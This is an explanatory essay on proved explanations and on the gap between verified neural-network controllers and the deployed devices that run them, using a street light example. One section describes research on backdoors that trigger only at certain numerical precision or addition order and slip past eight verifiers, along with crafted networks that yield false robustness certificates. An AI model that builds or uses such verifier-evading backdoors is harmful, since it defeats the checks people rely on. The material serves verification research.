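The reversed method is the clear choice for minimum explanations, since the other two methods that guarantee them timed out on most runs. The incremental method is usually enough for a minimal explanation, but minimal explanations can differ considerably in size. On GridWorld, explanations from the one-shot and incremental methods, which both guarantee minimality, averaged 33 and 18 inputs respectively.

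For one eight-step GridWorld path, five of the 64 recorded inputs were enough to force the whole path. These were part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. The TurtleBot results come from an easier setting than normal driving, because every step except possibly the last was a turn on the spot. Such a turn shifts each lidar reading by one place and leaves the distance to the target unchanged.

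Bassan and colleagues also used SHAP and LIME, another method for scoring inputs, to choose sets of the same size as the proved explanations. For single GridWorld decisions, LIME's set was a valid explanation 15% of the time and SHAP's 2%. For the TurtleBot, the figures were 20% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither method exceeded 2.1% on either task. This is a harsh test, since neither method is designed to find sufficient sets, and a set of minimum size has no room for an unnecessary input. If only one set of five inputs out of eight is valid, a random pick finds it about 2% of the time. Still, the results show that the top-scoring inputs usually don't guarantee the decision.

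### Work since 2023

Newer methods have surpassed Bassan and colleagues' method for explaining single decisions. The greedy algorithm releases one input per query, and it would be unsound to release several at once just because each can be released safely alone. In the street light example, with signals of 0 or 0.5 and assumption A, releasing only p or only r leaves the lamp lit in rule 8, but releasing both allows p = 0 and r = 0, which turns it off.

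*FAME* avoids this by using linear bounds. For each input in a batch, it calculates the most that input could push the network towards a different decision, and it releases the whole batch if the total is too small to change the outcome. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, it found explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for the earlier tool VERIX+. On another traffic-sign network, it was about ten times faster, but its explanations were slightly larger. The incremental method for runs could probably use similar bounds, since it also uses one copy of the network per query.

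*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) covers unlimited time, but for finite-state systems instead of neural networks. Some runs of these systems have no minimal explanation. Suppose a device grants every request, and somebody asks why it grants requests infinitely often. Any infinite set of requests is a sufficient explanation, and it remains sufficient after one request is removed, so none of these sets is minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe conclude that the duality between the two kinds of explanation fails in this setting, although every minimal contrastive run still changes at least one event in every minimal explanation.

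To fix this, they give a property of the inputs as the reason, such as "requests keep coming". They prove that there is always a single weakest property that guarantees the outcome. This property is the same for every run with that outcome, so it describes when the outcome happens in general but explains little about one particular night. A street light with a few possible readings has finitely many states, so the method could apply to it directly. A controller with continuous readings would first need a finite model.

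### Installing a decision tree instead

Another approach replaces the learned controller with a decision tree and verifies the tree. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) does this for heating and cooling. It starts with a neural network that predicts a room's temperature and a planner that uses the network to test 1,000 random action sequences, then takes the first step of the best one. The planner's choices were erratic even for the same weather and time of day, with a more than 10% chance each of choosing the lowest heating setpoint, 15 °C, and the highest, 22 °C.

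To extract a tree, An and colleagues took past conditions from the building's records and added a little random noise. They ran the planner repeatedly on each condition and kept its most frequent choice, then fitted a tree to these examples. The tree reads room temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, sunlight and the number of occupants. They checked three criteria:

- If the room is too warm, the setpoint is below the current temperature.
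- If the room is too cold, the setpoint is above the current temperature.
- If the room is comfortable, it is likely to stay so.

A program can prove exactly whether the tree meets the two criteria for uncomfortable rooms, because each leaf gives one setpoint for a box of inputs and the program can check the leaves one by one. If a leaf fails, the program changes its setpoint to the middle of the comfort range. The Pittsburgh tree had 599 leaves and needed no corrections, while the Tucson tree had 1,646 and needed 88, all for rooms that were too cold.

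The algorithm as printed checks only leaves whose whole box lies outside the comfort range, so it can miss faulty leaves that lie partly inside it. In winter that range starts at 20 °C. A leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C with a setpoint of 19 °C would not be checked, although its setpoint is too low at 19.5 °C. Checking every leaf that overlaps the uncomfortable range fixes this.

The criterion for comfortable rooms is an estimate because it relies on sampling and the learned temperature model. The share of safe cases was 94.6% in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson. These figures are not the chance of a comfortable day, although An and colleagues argue that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking many steps ahead. If each 15-minute step had an independent 94.6% chance of being safe, a whole hour would have only an 80% chance.

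In a simulated January, the tree saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's default rules. CLUE, an earlier learned controller, saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. The tree's savings were about 15% larger in Pittsburgh and 121% larger in Tucson, and An and colleagues report an average increase in savings of 68.4%. Comfort improved by an average of 14.8% over CLUE, and a decision took 0.19 milliseconds instead of 326.

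All of these guarantees apply to the tree, not to the planner it learned from. Wherever An and colleagues corrected a leaf, they deliberately made the tree depart from the planner's examples. If the planner still controls the building, the proof doesn't apply to it. *FAME* gives the same warning about explanations computed on surrogates. A guarantee carries over to the original controller only if somebody also proves that the two controllers agree. The street light's four-question tree meets this condition because it matches its network exactly. For a larger network, an engineer could use a verifier to check whether the network makes the same choice as the tree throughout each leaf's box.

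The tests on the path to a leaf also form a sufficient explanation of the tree's decision, though often not a minimal one. For rule 8, the street light's tree tests motion, darkness, the receiver and the signal, but the verifier shows that motion is irrelevant. Turning a tree into prose can lose the guarantee. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that fits a tree to a policy and has a language model write the explanation. A proof about the tree wouldn't cover the language model's wording.

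### Objections

Some proved explanations are too long to read. Nobody can take in an explanation made of 322 pixels, and a tree with 599 leaves is readable only one path at a time. City controllers often have few inputs, which limits the length of an explanation, and a narrower question can shorten it further. "Why was the lamp lit?" can have a shorter answer than "Why did the light produce exactly this lamp setting, signal and listening decision?" If a minimum explanation is still long, the decision depends on many readings together, and a shorter account would lose the guarantee.

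The complaint that the guarantee covers inputs that never occur is harder to answer. Without assumption A, the street light's explanation needs an extra fact to allow for a signal of 1, even if no light ever sends one. An engineer can exclude impossible inputs, as Bassan and colleagues do by restricting which state can follow which. But each exclusion is an environment assumption, and the explanation is no longer guaranteed if that assumption stops holding. Image methods such as *FAME* usually let pixels outside the explanation vary only slightly from their actual values. This avoids nonsense images, but the explanation shows only why the decision survives a little noise, not what would happen if a lorry hid half the sign. The permitted inputs therefore need to be printed beside every explanation.

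Computing time matters less for devices like these than for image classifiers. A program can check all 16 subsets of the street light's inputs at once, and an investigator can wait hours for an answer about one accident. But an operator deciding whether to override a traffic signal needs an answer quickly, so explanations for operators have to come from bounds that are fast to compute or from a decision tree that is already installed.

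Finally, a proof doesn't show that anybody understands the device better. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, found in a study of 100 people that contrastive explanations helped them understand and trust a robot's plans, but those explanations came from a planning model, with no neural network or verifier involved. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), methods for evaluating explanations mostly suit one-off predictions and don't carry over directly to learned policies. The best available reply is that a proof settles whether the explanation is true, so only its usefulness has to be tested on people. For the street light, researchers could show residents the explanation "it was dark and a signal of 0.5 arrived" and ask whether the lamp would have been off without the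 signal. A yes would mean that the explanation had misled them, even though it was proved correct.

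## From the proved model to the installed device

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The chip in a street light rounds its results, and it runs the network inside a larger program that reads sensors, waits for radio messages and switches the lamp. Engineers also usually give the verifier an exported copy of the trained model. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that the verified model can therefore differ from what the device runs.

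### What changes on the chip

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits. In that format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 because rounding removes the 1 after the addition. If the chip subtracts first, the answer is 1. With 64-bit numbers, it is 1 in either order. Programmers don't always control the order, since some settings let the compiler rearrange sums, and a graphics processor splits long sums among many threads. The same code can also run at different precisions on different boards. The street light's program declares its numbers as "double", which means 32 bits on an Arduino Uno and 64 on an Arduino Due.

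Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are around one part in ten million, too small to matter to the street light. Smaller number formats are a bigger concern. *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) reports that typical systems have less than 1 megabyte of memory, and often between 64 and 256 kilobytes. To fit a network into that memory, engineers quantise it, replacing its weights and intermediate values with small integers multiplied by a fixed scale. Most use 8 bits, partly because chips handle integers faster and with less energy. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) describes a way to run 16-bit networks on one widely used family of chips with almost the same resources as 8-bit networks. Where the method works, it reduces rounding error.

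Small chips also avoid calculating e^z. A common substitute for the squashing function is a straight line, which for this network is 0.5 − 0.2z, cut off at 0 and 1. If the street light uses that line throughout, the lamp value at half-light without motion rises from 0.393 to 0.405. The new value is above every possible off/dim threshold, so the lamp lights an empty street at dusk. P1 and P2 still hold, so the substitution only wastes electricity.

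Rounding can also break a proof that an output never falls as an input rises. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), another substitute that takes little compute, never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less at x = 15.000003. A property such as "more motion never lowers the lamp value" may therefore hold for the model but fail by a tiny amount on the chip.

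Mistakes outside the network can matter more than any of this. In Nascimento and Lucena's printed code, the routine for a dim lamp turns the first LED on and then, in the next line, off. The second line was presumably meant for the second LED. With the code as printed, a light going from off to dim stays dark except for a flash too brief to see, even though its network satisfies P1. The routine for "off" turns off the second LED twice and never the first. The prototypes worked, so the mistakes may exist only in the paper, but nobody can confirm that without the installed file.

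The network proof also leaves out the program's timing. The program checks the radio for a signal before it runs the network. If that check waits until a signal arrives, a listening light whose neighbour sends nothing never reaches the lamp decision. A closed-loop proof also assumes a fixed step length, so an engineer has to measure the longest time a full cycle takes on the chip.

### A network built to fool verifiers

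Szász and colleagues showed how far a deployed network can depart from the proved one. They added a backdoor, a hidden part that produces wrong answers under a chosen condition, to a network that recognises handwritten digits. A special input usually triggers a backdoor, but this one depended on the machine's numerical precision. One neuron added constants such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and the result, which varies with precision, determined whether the backdoor opened. On a machine with the chosen precision, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%.

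Three other versions behaved differently depending on the order of additions. On a graphics processor, with the same software library in both cases, one of them failed when it classified images one at a time but worked normally when it classified them ten at a time. The team then ran eight verifiers on 100 images each.

| Verifiers | Precision trigger | Order trigger 1 | Order trigger 2 | Order trigger 3 |
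|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest, builds on β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the second order trigger to luck, because those methods don't guarantee them. The third trigger never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still find it.

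This attack requires someone to choose the weights maliciously. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) offers evidence about ordinary networks. Murray tested a formally verified program that certifies that small changes to an image can't alter its classification. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only for changes of up to about 0.000002. The certificates normally cover changes of 0.14 to 0.3, and a search at those sizes found no false ones. He then modified the networks by adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, but the search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates for ordinary test images.

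Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained controller whose properties hold by a wide margin, but a serious one if the network comes from an untrusted supplier or a property barely holds. Chips in small devices usually add numbers in a fixed order, which is an advantage because Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the device.

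### How much the printed weights can prove

One of the street light's properties holds by only 0.0009: with the light sensor stuck at "bright", the lamp lights for a passer-by with L ≈ 0.4027. Each weight, printed to one decimal, may be off by up to 0.05. In the worst case z0 falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and z1 rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Then

h0 ≈ 0.332, h1 ≈ 0.310, y ≈ 1.75 × 0.332 − 0.35 × 0.310 ≈ 0.472, L ≈ 0.384.

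At the other extreme, L is about 0.421, so the missing decimals can move L by about 0.019 in either direction, roughly twenty times the margin.

This isn't yet a counterexample, because different weights would also shift the range of thresholds that fits the log. The following weights do provide one, and all of them round to the printed values:

| | p | l | m | r | Weight in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
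| First hidden neuron | 1.24 | −0.84 | 1.56 | −0.46 | 1.74 |
| Second hidden neuron | 1.56 | −0.76 | 1.54 | −0.34 | −0.36 |

With these weights, the lamp value is 0.390 in the logged half-light case without motion and 0.403 in the logged dark case with a signal. The lamp was off in the first case and dim in the second, so the threshold lies between these two values. In the case of the passer-by under the stuck sensor, the value is 0.388, so the lamp stays off.

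P1 and P2 still hold, whatever the missing decimals are. The hardest case for P2 is dusk with the receiver off. In that case, h0 is at least 0.018 lower than in the logged dark case with a signal, and h1 is at least 0.034 higher. Both differences lower y and so raise L. The lamp was lit in the logged case, so it is also lit at dusk with the receiver off. The same comparison proves P1 by a wider margin.

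An engineer can therefore claim P1 and P2, under assumption A, for any network whose weights round to the printed ones and whose lamp decisions match the log. Claiming that a passer-by is lit at any light-sensor reading requires the actual weights and threshold from the device. Reading these to three decimals would determine L to within about 0.0002.

### Borderline counterexamples in the 2026 contest

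The verification contest had a similar problem with counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a counterexample to miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another found a valid counterexample to the loosened version.

Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rule, which requires the input in a counterexample to meet the stated conditions exactly. The organisers ignore the output that the tool reports and run the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the resulting output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The tool that submitted it still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be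 used to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

Suppose the property is "L is above 0.40". An input with L = 0.39995 refutes it. An input with L = 0.40005 earns points even though it satisfies the property.

ONNX Runtime also rounds, so for an input extremely close to the limit, the verdict can depend on the order in which a given version adds numbers. Using the same version each time makes the verdict repeatable, but doesn't guarantee that it's correct for a device that runs different code. Engineers should replay any borderline counterexample on the device itself.

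### Proving properties of the rounded network

For a small controller, the exhaustive check can use the installed program itself. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that people mostly verify networks on computers and servers, but an engineer can check 24 input combinations on the street light's own chip. The check is still practical with a finer light sensor. An Arduino Uno reads a sensor as one of 1,024 values, and assumption A leaves eight combinations of the other inputs, which makes 8,192 runs. The printed LED routine also depends on the lamp's previous setting, so each run must be repeated for each of the three previous settings. At 10 milliseconds a run, the whole check takes about four minutes. It covers rounding, the compiler and the LED mistake, provided that the program keeps no other state between runs.

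Larger controllers need a proof, and there are two ways to get one. The first is to bound the rounding error and compare it with the margin. Suppose the printed weights were exact and the chip stored them in steps of 1/64 and the hidden values in steps of 1/256. This rounding could change L by up to about 0.004 in the stuck-sensor case, according to a general estimate. P2's margin of 0.025 is larger than this error, but the stuck-sensor margin of 0.0009 is not. The second way is to verify the quantised network itself. For the stuck sensor, the rounded numbers give L ≈ 0.4020, which is still above the highest possible threshold of 0.4018, so the direct check succeeds even though the general bound was too coarse to settle this case.

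*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) automates the first approach for ReLU networks. A quantised neuron rounds its weighted sum to a whole number and limits the result to between 0 and a maximum. Between those limits, rounding changes the sum by at most one half, so the staircase-shaped graph of the rounded sum lies between two parallel lines. The method calculates such bounds through the quantised network, does the same for the original, and subtracts one result from the other. Its more precise version was tested on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks against an earlier tool, QEBVerif. For the two smallest input regions, it gave error bounds 70 to 85% narrower in 65 to 80% less time. For larger regions, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower.

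Murray's remedy for 32-bit networks also adds a rounding allowance to the margin that a certificate requires, and it takes milliseconds per input. He checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. The theory does not cover smooth functions such as the one the street light uses.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verification with a fixed number format is NP-complete, as it is with exact numbers. Many readers took an older result to mean that quantisation makes verification fundamentally harder, but that result allowed specifications about individual bits and treated the number format as a separate part of the problem.

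A designer can also avoid the gap between the proved model and the installed device from the start. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair are exact Boolean circuits, made mostly of 64-entry tables, so they need no floating-point multiplication. The verifier can therefore check the same circuit that the chip runs.

### Checking the verifier and the code

A verifier can give a wrong answer because of bugs or rounding errors. A proof certificate guards against both by letting a separate program check the result. The certificate records how the verifier split the problem and gives the Farkas multipliers for each final case. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a numerical error in the verifier shows up as a case that fails this check.

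Such proofs can be huge. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove the steps that the final argument doesn't use. The table gives averages on a single processor, with proof size measured in steps.

| Networks | Verification time | Proof size before and after | Checking time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 0.6 s | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 s |
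| Safety certificates (65–198 neurons) | 93 s | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 s |
| ACAS Xu (300 neurons) | 295 s | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 7.8 s |

For controllers of this size, the extra computation is no reason to go without a certificate, but the choice of checker matters. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into the verifier Marabou, which Isac and colleagues used, calculates in floating point. Desmartin and colleagues built theirs to avoid the rounding errors this can introduce. With either checker, the certificate applies to the network as calculated with exact numbers, so the checks on rounding in the installed network are still needed.

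Checking the C code directly would cover both, but the tools aren't ready for whole networks. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 C programs with known answers, from single functions to full networks, and ran eight general-purpose code verifiers on each for up to 15 minutes. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. It solved 16 of the 108 problems in one group of networks, and when layers were wider than four neurons it found only violations. Its 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 programs with ten errors, and its 2026 version solved 114 with none.

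These tools are better suited to the code around the network. Checking the requirement "after the command for dim, exactly one LED is on" involves no difficult arithmetic and would expose the mistake in the printed routine.

### What a reviewer should receive

A reviewer can't check any of this from the word "verified" alone. The following list, which uses the street light as an example, would be enough to repeat the work.

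| Item | For the street light |
|---|---|
| Specification | P1 and P2, and the requirement about people on the street that they stand for |
| Assumptions | A, with the line of code that enforces it; a working motion sensor |
| Model and code versions | Full-precision weights, both thresholds, source code, compiler and settings, chip, and a digital fingerprint of the installed file |
| Tool output | Query, tool version, log and any certificate; results of all 24 combinations on the chip |
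| Unresolved cases | Light sensor stuck at "bright"; the meaning of the listening output |
| Explanation tests | Four-question tree: right in 24 of 24 cases; rule read from the log: 21 of 24 |
| Monitor plan | Alarms if p = 0 and r is not 0, or if the motion sensor detects nobody all day; who responds, and how |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Comparing it with the fingerprint of the file on the device takes seconds and catches the simplest failure, an update that nobody verified. This comparison can't show that the model describes the chip correctly. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) likewise states that its machine-checked proofs don't establish that an installed quantiser follows the declared model. The results from the chip itself provide that evidence.

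### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It is debatable whether this includes a network that only retimes green phases. The Act's definition covers components whose failure endangers people, but recital 55 describes safety components of infrastructure as parts the system could function without.

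The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's software versions, intended hardware, signed test reports and plan for monitoring it in use. The system must also log events, allow human oversight and be as resilient as possible to faults in itself and its surroundings. These requirements overlap with much of the list above, but they don't include a formal proof or a record of what a verifier left undecided. For road traffic and utilities, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body, so a city has good reason to ask for the full list in its contract.

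A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A self-adapting street light might therefore avoid a new assessment if its documents state that it installs new weights only after they pass P1 and P2.

Under the 2024 text, these high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as road traffic, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Providers should check the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, for the binding date.

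IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades software tools by the damage their errors can do. A compiler needs stronger evidence than a verifier because it can introduce a fault, while a verifier can only miss one. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives non-binding guidance on AI in safety functions. It sorts AI into three groups: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. Unlike a camera-based controller, a nine-neuron light with 24 possible inputs plausibly belongs in the first group. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess a neural network's robustness with formal methods, but it covers only the network, so the LED routine would need a separate check.
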